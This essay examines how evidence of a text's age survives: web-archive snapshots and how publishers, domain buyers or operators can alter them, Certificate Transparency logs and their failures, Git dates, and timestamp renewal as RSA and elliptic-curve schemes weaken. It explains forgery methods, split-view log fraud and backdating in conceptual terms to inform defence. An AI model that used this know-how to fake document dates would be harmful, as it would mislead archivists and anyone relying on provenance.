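The researchers altered only snapshots of their own pages. Their attacks let a publisher change archived copies of its own pages, but not of anyone else's. Such attacks could be useful to a newspaper that edits stories silently or a government that has deleted an embarrassing document.

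These attacks are also of little use for faking a pre-2022 date now, because the dormant reference has to be in the page when the crawler arrives. A marketing firm that wants AI text to appear under a 2015 date would need a page that someone prepared for this purpose in 2015, and very few people can have done that. The attack is a bigger problem for snapshots that archives are making today, which readers in the 2030s may treat as a record of 2026.

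But old pages can contain similar openings by accident, and a stranger can sometimes exploit one by buying an abandoned domain. In *Rewriting History*, a 2017 study of the Wayback Machine, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner found that a 2011 snapshot of the Reuters website depended on a separate domain that nobody owned any more. Without breaking into the archive, they bought the domain and replaced text and images in the snapshot with implausible content that every visitor then saw. They switched the attack off once they had confirmed that it worked.

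Lerner and colleagues found that a large fraction of archived pages were vulnerable to at least one of their three attacks, though in most cases only the owner of a particular domain could carry it out. For material from before the cutoff, this is more worrying than the 2025 result because the attacker doesn't need to have planned the attack before the page was archived. Pages from the 2000s and 2010s often loaded parts from other companies' sites, and as those companies close, their domains come up for sale to buyers who could then carry out the attack.

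The Wayback Machine responded by instructing browsers not to load material from outside the archive, and by adding a display that compares when each part of a page was captured with the snapshot's date. Kirchner and colleagues got past the first defence, but with pages they had built for that purpose. They did not test whether an outsider could still get past it on an ordinary old page.

Many archives return a page's original main file on request. This file gives a suspicious reader a fairly good check on what the page said, although it lacks any words that a script adds in the browser. Aturban and colleagues warn that some archives modify even these raw copies, but such changes are unlikely to add new paragraphs to an article.

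### The operator needs no trick

An archive's operator, or an intruder with the same access, can edit the stored files. In October 2024 attackers broke into the Internet Archive, took a database of 31 million users' login credentials and defaced its home page. Kirchner and colleagues mention the breach but do not report any altered snapshots. The Archive publishes hashes of its WARC files and of individual captures, but these are much better evidence if someone outside the Archive saved them before the intrusion. The 2017 timestamping of the Archive's books and films would not help, because it left out the web snapshots.

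Archive.today is a documented case of an operator changing snapshots. Nobody has publicly established who runs the site. Mitchsavl (2026) describes the case in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, published in Wikipedia's community newspaper. In January 2026 the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with requests. The blog's owner, Jani Patokallio, had published an investigation into the operator's identity. On 18 February Wikipedia's editors saw evidence that the operator had also edited archived pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with Patokallio's name.

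Two days later the editors agreed to stop using the site, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* reports 695,000 links on 400,000 pages, with about 15% of the links thought to be irreplaceable. That would be roughly 100,000 citations with no other copy. The French Wikipedia followed, but an administrator declined to block the site across all Wikimedia projects based on one edition's decision.

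Some editors objected that the evidence concerned a single personal feud. It does reveal little about the rest of the collection, and the operator probably never bothered to tamper with a forum post about a dishwasher. But readers can't tell which pages the operator cared about. The archive had resisted dishonest publishers better than the others in Kirchner and colleagues' tests, but its own operator turned out to be dishonest.

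### Pages that were never saved, and pages now out of reach

Web pages disappear quickly. Kirchner and colleagues cite two studies of link rot, the breaking of links as pages move or vanish. A 2003 study found almost 5% of links broken after two weeks. A more recent one found that almost a quarter of links to COVID-19 dashboards had broken within a year or two.

Web archives can't show a page that nobody copied before it disappeared. The online magazine Salon announced in November 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026) reports that the archive holds more than 250,000 of Salon's articles, and that it was unclear how long the originals would stay online. If the site goes offline, any article missing from the archive may be lost permanently.

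Publishers have begun to shut out the Internet Archive's crawlers, mainly because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, checked the robots.txt files (lists of pages that a site asks crawlers to avoid) in a database of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one crawler linked to the Archive. USA Today Co. owned about four-fifths of those 241 sites. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, put the count at 382 in May, including 342 local outlets.

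The increase partly reflects a wider search, since the reporters checked more sites themselves and added crawler names to their list. Some of the blocks may also have no effect, because Mark Graham of the Wayback Machine says the archive does not use one of the listed crawler names. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles this way.

A robots.txt file is only a request, and the archives that Kirchner and colleagues tested either ignored the researchers' file or never fetched it. But heise's *Fighting AI training* reports that the Internet Archive seems to be complying with the recent blocks, including those by *El País* and *Le Monde*. The *New York Times* also uses technical barriers, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. Reddit, which holds many of the web's old conversations, began blocking the Internet Archive in 2025, according to Lozo's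 *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's* Wayback Machine (2026).

Blocking a crawler stops new snapshots but leaves existing ones available, while excluding a site from the Wayback Machine hides the old snapshots too. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* relays that searches for the *Des Moines Register* return a message that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine". The *Guardian* still lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the public interface, according to a summary of WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). The evidence may survive on the Archive's disks, but readers cannot use it to date an article.

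### What a second archive adds

A matching copy in a second archive protects well against a dishonest archive operator but poorly against a dishonest publisher. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator has altered one snapshot in a thousand, and that a publisher has shown crawlers a false page in another one in a thousand. A single snapshot is then wrong about twice in a thousand. If two separately run archives agree, both operators would have to have made the same change, which would happen by chance less than once in a million. But the publisher could have shown both crawlers the same false page, so the one-in-a-thousand risk from the publisher remains.

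Kirchner and colleagues point out that a publisher can also block the crawlers of every archive it cannot manipulate, so that the only snapshot is in one it can. A page found in only one archive therefore deserves a little more suspicion, though most such pages are in only one because no other crawler happened to visit.

The copies have to come from separate visits to the original site, because an archive that saves another's replay repeats whatever the other showed. A copy of a replay is still useful as a record of the first archive's behaviour. *The Disintegration Loops* (2026), by the web-archiving research group WS-DL, treats the archive.today affair as a new reason to make such copies, and one Wikipedia editor posted archived copies of the altered pages as evidence. However, each round of copying can lose part of the page. Researchers have also proposed storing hashes of snapshots in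 several archives, but Aturban and colleagues say that all such projects are still proofs of concept.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published its crawls of the web since 2008, is the most useful second source for older text. It samples the web and does not try to save every page. *Common Crawl archive search*, the website for Crawlback's search tool, describes a collection of more than 300 billion pages that only partly overlaps with the Wayback Machine. The tool shows the captured HTML without running its scripts, which prevents the anachronistic attacks.

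If a Common Crawl archive from late 2015 also contained the dishwasher post, a forger would have had to alter two unconnected collections to fake it, so the reader could be confident that the post existed by then.

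## Do append-only logs last?

Individual logs rarely last long. In Certificate Transparency, the largest working system of append-only logs, failures ended 16 logs between 2016 and 2025, and operators routinely shut down healthy logs once the certificates in them have expired. After a log shuts down, its contents can still be good evidence if someone outside the log kept the right pieces.

### What the logs hold

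When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a statement that links the site's name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. Any authority a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site, which the network company Cloudflare compares to "a castle with 150 doors". In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar, forged a Google certificate and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran.

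A team at Google responded with public logs of certificates, so that site owners could spot ones they had never requested. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the design. An authority sends a preliminary copy of a new certificate to a log, and the log's server immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. The timestamp includes the time of arrival and is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, in practice 24 hours. The authority normally embeds it in the finished certificate. At regular intervals the server adds the waiting certificates to a Merkle tree and signs the new root together with the time and the number of entries. By 2025 the logs had recorded more than 17 billion certificates.

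To keep out spam, the logs accept only certificates that trace back to a recognised authority, so nobody could have logged the dishwasher post. If the forum obtained a certificate in 2016, the log entry is good evidence that the site's name was in use that year, but it isn't evidence about any of the posts.

### Who checks the operators

Chrome, Firefox and Safari reject a certificate unless it carries signed promises from at least two logs to include it. The browser checks the signatures, but Treitz (2026) found in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that no major browser with public documentation checks whether the certificate is in the log. Requesting proof from the log would slow the connection and reveal to the log's operator which sites the user visits.

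Monitors do most of the checking. These programs download every entry, recompute the root and alert site owners to unexpected certificates. Logged entries helped to expose rogue certificates from Symantec, then a large certificate authority. But monitors can't detect a certificate that a log operator promised to add and never did. Google therefore collects a random sample of promises from Chrome users who have opted in, and looks for the matching entries in the logs.

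Treitz's formal analysis shows that the basic system can identify whoever is at fault only if the log is honest. Google's auditing can remove that requirement, but having readers compare signed roots can't, because two readers may hold the same root and both be unaware that a certificate is missing.

Auditing has caught real failures. *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2023* (Thompson, 2023) reports that Chrome's auditing and Cloudflare's monitoring independently found that a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert had broken promises to add certificates. The log had issued those promises within a single half-hour, five days earlier. Nobody could list all the affected certificates, and Chrome retired the log.

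### Checking that a log has only grown

The toy hash tree from the timestamp discussion can also serve as a log. Suppose the log has four entries on Monday, with hashes 12, 47, 85 and 31, and a monitor saves the root, 99. By Tuesday the log has eight entries and the root is 30. The monitor needs to check whether Monday's entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

The operator sends a consistency proof, which here is the number 19, the combined hash of the four new entries. The monitor calculates 3 × 99 + 7 × 19 = 430 and keeps the last two digits, 30, which match Tuesday's root. Because 99 commits to the four old entries, the new tree must contain them.

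If the operator had altered the third entry overnight, changing its hash to 86, the left half of the tree would have come to 20 and Tuesday's root to 93. The monitor would still combine its saved 99 with 19, get 30 and notice the mismatch. The operator could get 93 by sending 28 in place of 19, but this works only with the toy rule, not with SHA-256.

One hash is enough here because the old log is the left half of the new one. A monitor that had saved the root after six entries, 84, would need the three hashes 99, 41 and 28. It combines 99 and 41 to get 84, which matches its saved root. It then combines 41 and 28 to get 19, and 99 and 19 to get 30, the new root. Laurie and colleagues show that a proof for a log of *n* entries never needs more than log₂(*n*) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For a log of 1.25 billion entries, that is at most 32 hashes, or one kilobyte.

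### Git dates

Git, which most software developers use to track versions of their code, also links its records by hash. Each saved version, called a commit, contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every later one.

Git takes commit dates from the author's own computer, and it has a standard option for setting them to any value. In 2026 a short script can create a project with daily commits dated from 2012 to 2022, and every hash in it will be correct. Signing the commits doesn't help, because the author can sign false dates too.

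In Certificate Transparency, the log's server records when a certificate arrives, and the submitter can't choose that time. The operator could still lie about it, but must publish a new signed root at least once a day, each with a later timestamp than the last, so an entry dated last year among today's additions would stand out to any monitor.

A Git date on its own is therefore about as good as a date in a forum's database. Better evidence comes from outside the project, such as a copy someone else downloaded at the time or the copy in GitHub's 2020 Arctic Code Vault. A cryptographic timestamp on one commit also works well, and it covers all the earlier commits in its history, because each commit's hash is included in the next.

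### Two histories for two readers

A consistency proof checks a log only against what the same reader saw before, so a dishonest operator can show different histories to different readers (a split view).

Suppose the operator shows monitors the eight-entry log with the root 30, but shows one victim a log whose last entry is a forged certificate with the hash 59 instead of 58, which makes the root 73. Even if the victim had saved Monday's root, the operator can supply 68 as the consistency proof, because 3 × 99 + 7 × 68 = 773, which ends in 73. Everyone's checks succeed, and no monitor sees the forged certificate.

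Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove that a log had signed conflicting records, but only if someone holds both. Laurie and colleagues expected readers to exchange roots, and left the method to a later document. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that such exchange is hard to build between ordinary users and does not scale, and proposes using outside witnesses.

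A witness stores the last root it signed for each log. When an operator submits a new root with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof and signs the root if the proof is valid. A witness that had signed root 30 would not sign root 73. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets a reader's software require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before it trusts an inclusion proof. The victim's software would then reject the false root immediately, so the fraud would not go undetected for months.

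If a log has *M* witnesses and a root needs *N* signatures, two conflicting roots can both qualify only if at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses sign both. With 15 witnesses and a minimum of eight signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough for both roots to qualify. With a minimum of 12, the operator would need nine dishonest witnesses, but the log would stall whenever more than three witnesses were offline.

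According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, custodians were running 15 small witness devices. Google's TrustFabric team was behind all of them, so they were not fully independent of one another. An earlier witness network watched logs for software such as Android and the Go programming language, but its list included no logs for website certificates. Google's production witnesses were still in preparation in 2026, according to transparency.dev. Witnesses can vouch that everyone sees the same log, but they can't vouch that its entries are true because they don't read them.

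### Twenty-three failures

In his 2025 talk *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer counts 23 failures since 2016. He runs the monitor Cert Spotter and has found several of the failures himself.

| What went wrong | Fatal | Nonfatal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator promised entries and never added them | 6 | 0 |
| Signed roots were inconsistent | 4 | 0 |
| Outage lasted several days | 3 | 2 |
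| Operator added entries after the deadline | 0 | 5 |
| Log lost data | 1 | 0 |
| An entry was internally inconsistent | 1 | 0 |
| Somebody outside could have had the log's private key | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 7 |

Most of the failures had ordinary engineering causes. Six came from issuing promises before the entries were safely in the tree, and another four probably did too. Six came from keeping the log in a database, which is harder to repair and scale than plain files. Fragile configuration and cosmic rays caused two each, and manual administration, too few resources and a security compromise caused one each. Ayer thinks a few design changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

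No dishonest operator appears on the list. That is reassuring, but the list would also omit any split view that went undetected.

*DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) describes a typical case, in which the company lost three logs in March 2025. The database behind one of them could handle 10,000 disk operations a second and needed at least 20,000. On 17 March, Google warned DigiCert about missed deadlines, and automatic alerts went off for days, but staff took no action on that log until 31 March. DigiCert blamed too many alerts, gaps in training and unclear responsibility. New logs fail as well. The network operator IPng started a family of logs on 24 August 2025 and had to retire one of them on 8 September, after a software bug put wrong data into its tree.

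Ayer does not count how many logs were running, so the tally can't be converted into a failure rate. If an average of 25 logs were in service over the ten years, 16 fatal failures would be 6.4% a year, and a log would have about a 27% chance of lasting twenty years. If the average was 50, the rate would be 3.2% and the chance about 52%. Both averages are illustrative, and hardly any log is meant to run for twenty years.

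### Why one wrong bit ends a log

On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alert because the root it had calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log did not match the one DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the fault to entry 65,562,066. Ayer flipped each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn until one version turned up in the tree. Ayer's message to the operators' mailing list points out that, in the usual text encoding, the correct hash began "ty69" and the stored one "ti69". A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before DigiCert signed the root.

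DigiCert could not repair this. It could not replace the entry with one that matched the wrong hash, because nobody can construct a certificate to fit a given SHA-256 value. Issuing a corrected root would have created two signed roots for the same number of entries, which is what a split view would produce. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, survived a mismatch because its tree was right and only the data its server returned was wrong.

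Nessie 2024, another DigiCert log, failed differently in May 2023. A flipped bit garbled the public key in the log's copy of one certificate. The log built its tree on the garbled copy, so the hashes agreed with each other, but the entry no longer matched the certificate the authority had submitted. Correcting the entry would have contradicted the roots already signed, and the log was retired at the end of the month.

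Chrome treats accidents as severely as fraud because it cannot tell them apart. No website broke when Yeti 2022 failed. Each certificate carries promises from several logs, and browsers still count a retired log's earlier promises as long as at least one other log is in good standing.

The damage is smaller still for a historian. Only the certificate at position 65,562,066 in Yeti 2022 has lost its inclusion proof. Proofs for the others still lead to the signed root, because the calculation treats the wrong hash like any other. Anyone rebuilding the whole tree in 2050 would have to know about the error and put the wrong hash in that position, so a record of it needs to survive along with the log.

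### Switching logs off

Browsers need a log only while the certificates in it are valid, so operators divide their logs by expiry date. Yeti 2022, for example, took certificates due to expire in 2022. The maximum lifetime of a public website's certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 by March 2029.

The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has a procedure for closing a log. The operator announces the closure, stops accepting entries and publishes a final signed root. The operator can then destroy the private key. The log should stay online until all its certificates have expired or are in other logs. The procedure doesn't require the operator to keep the data after that.

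Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, announced in August 2025 that it would close all its logs of the original 2013 design. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) cites the logs' size and their cloud bills, which were "approaching seven figures" a year. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Each log held 7 to 10 terabytes in a single database, and a test log had already failed when its database reached its size limit.

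The old logs, named Oak, became read-only in December 2025 (McPherrin, 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*). In *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, McPherrin (2026) then announced the shutdown of the 2025 logs, with the 2026 logs to follow after the end of February. The replacement logs store entries as plain files and issue a promise only once the entry is in the tree, which removes the two most common causes of failure in Ayer's tally.

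### The volunteer archive

The old entries survive mainly because Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, began collecting them. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) describes a program that downloads a log, rebuilds its tree and checks the result against the last signed root. The program then packs the log into zip files of up to 16.8 million entries each and uploads them to the Internet Archive. Each file includes the signed root and the hashes needed to check it on its own. The first sample, a small DigiCert log from 2018, contained 90,785,920 entries in six files totaling 61.2 gigabytes.

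Google had kept copies of many old logs. Boneff announced in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (January 2026) that Google would turn off these copies within days, and referred users to the Internet Archive.

DigiCert's closures that summer show how easily a log can be lost. In *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs*, Roos (2026) announced on 26 May that a batch of expired logs would go offline on 4 June. Valsorda already had copies of most of them, but not of two from the second half of 2025. Each of those would take about four million requests to download, or a month and a half at one request a second. The day before the deadline, DigiCert agreed to keep the two running and allow faster downloads. Valsorda finished on 8 June, and DigiCert went ahead with the shutdown that week. It also promised longer notice in future.

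Some logs are too big for this arrangement. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, reports that one log exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item. Its operators now share it as a torrent, which users download from each other's computers, so it will be available for as long as somebody keeps a copy online. Reading the archive also takes special software. Umar (2026), in *Parsing & Accessing Shutdown Shards*, describes unzipping part of a log but not being able to work out how to extract a certificate from it.

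### Using a log as evidence decades later

In 2050, an author who wants to rely on an entry in an append-only log of documents will need the document, its inclusion proof and a root that a sceptic will accept. The author can easily save the document and its short proof while the log is running.

It is harder to convince a sceptic that the root is as old as the author says. The log operator's signature has the same weakness as a timestamping authority's, because anyone who steals the key can sign any date. This danger became real for one of DigiCert's logs in 2020, and Chrome announced the log's retirement in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*. Destroying the key when a log closes helps only if nobody has already copied it. Advances in mathematics or computing can also break the signature scheme.

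Copies of the root held by others are better evidence. Monitors keep these copies, and each witness signs the root with a different key. The operator could also timestamp the final root in Bitcoin when closing the log. That timestamp would show that every entry was in the log by the closing date, although it would not confirm the exact date on each entry.

An author who saved the document but not the proof depends on whoever kept the log to rebuild the proof. That requires only the hashes of the log's entries. For the 2018 sample, those hashes would fill about 2.9 gigabytes, roughly a twentieth of the archived size, so an archive with little money could keep them and drop the rest.

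Showing that something was *not* in a log, however, requires all of the entries. Ayer raised this problem in January 2026, after Valsorda's team took its oversized log offline. Anyone who had not already been monitoring the log then had to download the whole torrent to confirm what its final root covered. This requirement matters in authorship disputes, where one side may want to show that nobody registered the text earlier.

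Money is also a problem. Certificate authorities and browser makers pay for logs because they need them to keep the web working, and that need ends when the certificates expire. Kurt Roeckx, who was still working through some of the 2025 logs, wrote in the same discussion that he would probably stop because he lacked the resources. A log of human writing would be most useful long after its last entry, when nobody has a commercial reason to keep it running.

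## How can a timestamp outlive the cryptography it was made with?

A timestamp can outlive its cryptography if somebody stamps it again, with stronger algorithms, before the old ones fail. Cryptographers call this renewal. A timestamp that an authority signed in 2008 can still be good evidence in 2045, but only if every renewal came in time.

How urgent a renewal is depends on whether the authority's signature or the file's hash is weakening.

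### When the signing key breaks

Someone who works out an authority's secret key can backdate tokens just as if they had stolen it. Every genuine, unrenewed token signed with that key then becomes doubtful, because nobody can tell it from a forgery.

*I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes breaking two keys from E-Certify, a defunct Canadian certificate authority. RSA, the most widely used signature scheme on the early web, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large public number into its two prime factors. Anyone who factors the number can work out the secret key. E-Certify's two 512-bit keys shipped with the Netscape browser in March 1999. McPherrin took them from an archived copy of the browser and factored them on a desktop computer. Netscape had removed the keys in 2002, so this put no current users at risk. But if E-Certify had signed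 timestamps with those keys, the timestamps could no longer be trusted today unless somebody had renewed them.

Stamps that lead to an old newspaper or a Bitcoin block have no signing key to break.

### Second preimages and collisions

Attackers can exploit a weak hash function in two ways. In a second-preimage attack, they take an existing file and find a different one with the same hash. In a collision attack, they find any two files with the same hash.

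Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages. With a two-digit hash, like the toy hashes used earlier, a forger trying random files would need about 100 attempts to match one particular hash, but would typically find two files that match each other after about a dozen. For a sound hash of *n* bits, a second preimage takes about 2^*n* attempts and a collision about 2^(*n*/2). For SHA-256, that means 2^256 and 2^128 attempts, both far more than anyone can carry out.

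Researchers have produced collisions for both MD5 and SHA-1, the two functions that most software used before SHA-256, but nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on either. The first MD5 collisions were published in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now make one in seconds. For SHA-1, cryptographers described a way to find collisions faster than brute force in 2005, and a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017. The best second-preimage attack on MD5 dates from 2009 and would take about 2^123 steps, which is hardly better than guessing.

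An outsider in 2026 therefore can't write a new text to fit somebody else's 2010 stamp, even if the stamp is on an MD5 hash. The person who requested the stamp could have prepared two files with the same hash, stamped one and kept the other to show later. The known methods need both texts at the start, though, so the second would also date from 2010 or earlier. This trick matters in a dispute over which version of a contract somebody held, but it barely weakens the inference that a text is too old for AI to have written it.

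Collisions are more dangerous when an authority uses the weak hash in its own signatures. In 2008 researchers requested a harmless certificate from a commercial certificate authority that still signed with MD5. They had predicted the certificate's serial number and time, and had prepared a second certificate with the same MD5 hash that would have let them impersonate any website. The authority's signature on the first certificate was therefore also valid for the second. A timestamping authority that kept signing with a broken hash would in principle be open to the same attack, if its tokens had room for the specially prepared data. The forged token could carry any date, so a careful reader would have to distrust even the authority's older tokens.

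Git has traditionally used SHA-1 for commit hashes, so a timestamp on a commit is normally a timestamp on a SHA-1 hash. Gwern suggests stamping every file separately with SHA-256 at the start of a project, stamping commits for everyday changes, and restamping all the files at long intervals. Separate stamps also let an author show one file without handing over the whole project.

### The renewal rule

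In the paper that proposed using trees for timestamps, Bayer and colleagues also described how to renew a timestamp. The holder of a document *D* and its timestamp certificate *C* stamps the pair (*D*, *C*) with a better method before anyone can break the old one. The new stamp shows that *C* existed when nobody could forge such a certificate, so *C* must be genuine and its date is still valid.

The new timestamp has to cover the document as well as its old certificate. Haber and Stornetta suggested in 1991 that restamping the certificate alone would be enough, but the later paper corrects this. A certificate identifies a document only by its hash, so if attackers learn to make other files with that hash, a new stamp on the certificate fits those files just as well as the original. Covering the document itself with a stronger hash prevents attackers from substituting another file.

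*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), published as RFC 4998, is an internet standard for archives that may have to keep signed documents for 30 years or more. It gives two procedures for applying the rule. The first, timestamp renewal, deals with a weakening signature, a stolen key or an authority's expiring certificate. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one over it, without opening the files. If one hash tree covers a million files, one new timestamp renews them all.

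The second procedure, hash-tree renewal, is for a weakening hash function. For each file, the archive

1. hashes the file with a new, stronger function;
2. hashes all the earlier timestamps for that file with the same function;
3. joins the two results and hashes them together.

The archive then builds a new tree over these combined hashes and has an authority stamp the root. It has to read every file again, and reading a petabyte at one gigabyte a second takes more than eleven days. The archive can't renew a lost file's timestamp this way, but the loss doesn't affect the other files in the tree.

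*Renewing cryptographic timestamps*, a paper on hash renewal, notes that people more often discuss renewal in connection with new signing keys. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, has a function for each procedure (*Class ERSEvidenceRecord*).

### A short story from 2008

Suppose a writer finished a short story in 2008 and had an authority stamp it with the usual algorithms, a SHA-1 hash and a 1,024-bit RSA signature. By 2014 both looked weak, so the writer used hash-tree renewal. In January 2027 the hash from that renewal is still sound, but quantum computers are expected to break the signature, so timestamp renewal is enough. The new signature uses ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant scheme that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024.

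| Stamp | What it covers | Hash must hold until | Signature must hold until |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | The story | June 2014 (SHA-1) | June 2014 (RSA-1024) |
| June 2014 | The story and the 2008 stamp | The day of checking (SHA-256) | January 2027 (RSA-2048) |
| January 2027 | The 2014 stamp | The day of checking (SHA-256) | The day of checking (ML-DSA) |

A reader who checks the chain in 2045 applies the rule that Gondrom and colleagues set out. Each stamp must have been valid when somebody made the next one, and the last must be valid when the reader checks it. By 2045 a quantum computer may be able to forge both RSA signatures in minutes, but the story keeps its date of March 2008 because nobody could forge them in 2014 or, presumably, in January 2027.

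To apply the rule, the reader needs to know when each algorithm stopped being safe, and people can disagree about that. Gondrom and colleagues allow an archive to store a list of these dates, and give as examples RSA-1024 "valid until 2008" and SHA-1 until 2010. A reader who applied those dates strictly would reject the 2014 renewal as years too late, while a more lenient reader would accept it because nobody had publicly factored a 1,024-bit key or found a SHA-1 collision by then. Under the standard, the timestamps don't protect the list, so the reader has to confirm it from other sources.

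Now suppose the writer forgot about the stamp and first renewed it in January 2027. The chain proves that the story and its token existed in January 2027. The 2008 date counts only if nobody could have forged a 1,024-bit signature before the renewal, which is already doubtful. If the reader isn't convinced, they can be sure only that the story existed by 2027, which is too late to suggest a human author.

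A late renewal is still better than none, because it limits who could have forged the token. The reader in 2045 has to consider only the few organisations that could have done so by January 2027, and whether any of them would have forged a timestamp for a short story. Without the renewal, the reader would have to consider everyone with access to a quantum computer in 2045.

Renewal also fails if somebody secretly broke an algorithm before the renewal date. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend at least two parallel records, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature schemes. If each scheme had a hypothetical 2% chance of having been secretly broken, two records that both use RSA would still have a 2% chance of failing together, compared with about 0.04% for two records with unrelated schemes. A Bitcoin stamp is a good second record because its date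 doesn't depend on a signature.

### The end of 1,024-bit keys

On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number from an old public challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anybody can multiply them to check. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until another researcher reached 862 bits sixteen days before Weis's result. The gain came from better engineering rather than new mathematics.

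By the standard formula for this method's running time, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. That would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or a month on 10,000 GPUs if one memory-intensive stage could also be spread across them. At two dollars per GPU-hour, it would cost about $16 million. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis thinks 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. An attacker who obtained the authority's key this way could sign any number of false tokens, so the expense could make sense even though it would be far too high for backdating one short story.

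The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take on the order of a trillion GPU-years, about 35 billion times as much work as breaking RSA-896.

In September researchers also forged RSA-1024 signatures without factoring the key. Schneier (2026), in *New Attack Against RSA*, reports that the attack took 1,380 processor-core-years and works only on signatures without padding, the fixed formatting that software normally adds before signing. Timestamp tokens normally have padding, so this attack shouldn't work on them. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, then reduced the computation needed for such forgeries and found a way to factor the keys with less computation.

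The old timestamps at risk are therefore the unrenewed ones with RSA signatures of 1,024 bits or fewer, most of them from before the mid-2010s. These would also be among the most useful as evidence of human authorship. Timestamps with 2,048-bit signatures are safe from these attacks.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

Newer tokens came into question on 2 December 2026, when US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that eight companies, including Apple, Google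 and Microsoft, urged everyone to make the same move "as soon as possible".

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't said which schemes are affected. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

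Filippo Valsorda, the engineer who archives closed logs, used the NSA's guidance to try to work out which signature algorithms may be broken. The agency told operators to look for a list of algorithms that includes neither the larger elliptic curves nor RSA. Elliptic-curve signatures use much shorter keys than RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda infers that the common 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the one behind Ed25519 signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, but that RSA might be safe for now.

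Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified the curve P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the new list would look much the same with or without a new attack. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, advised more broadly that people assume it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai).

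If Valsorda is right, the weakness affects tokens signed with 256-bit curves and most Certificate Transparency logs, whose operators generally sign their roots with P-256. It would also affect the many witnesses for other logs that use Ed25519. Outsiders who kept copies of the real roots could still detect a forged one. If Prince's advice is closer to the truth, nearly every signed token from before the cutoff is at risk.

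Bitcoin timestamps should survive even if someone breaks the 256-bit elliptic curve that users sign payments with. A thief who could forge those signatures could steal coins, but the date of an old block doesn't depend on those signatures.

Most systems can respond to a broken signature scheme by switching to new keys. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June 2026 sets a 2031 deadline for doing this in important US government systems. New keys protect only new signatures, though, so the owner of a token issued in 2012 has to renew it separately, even if the authority that issued it switches on time.

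Anyone who holds a valuable old token can use OpenTimestamps today to put the hash of the file and token together into Bitcoin, without waiting for an authority with post-quantum keys. A reader in 2045 would then only have to believe that nobody had used the weakness to forge that token by December 2026. This is plausible while few people know the method, but it will become less plausible because two companies found these weaknesses separately within months, and others may too.

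### Quantum computers and the new signatures

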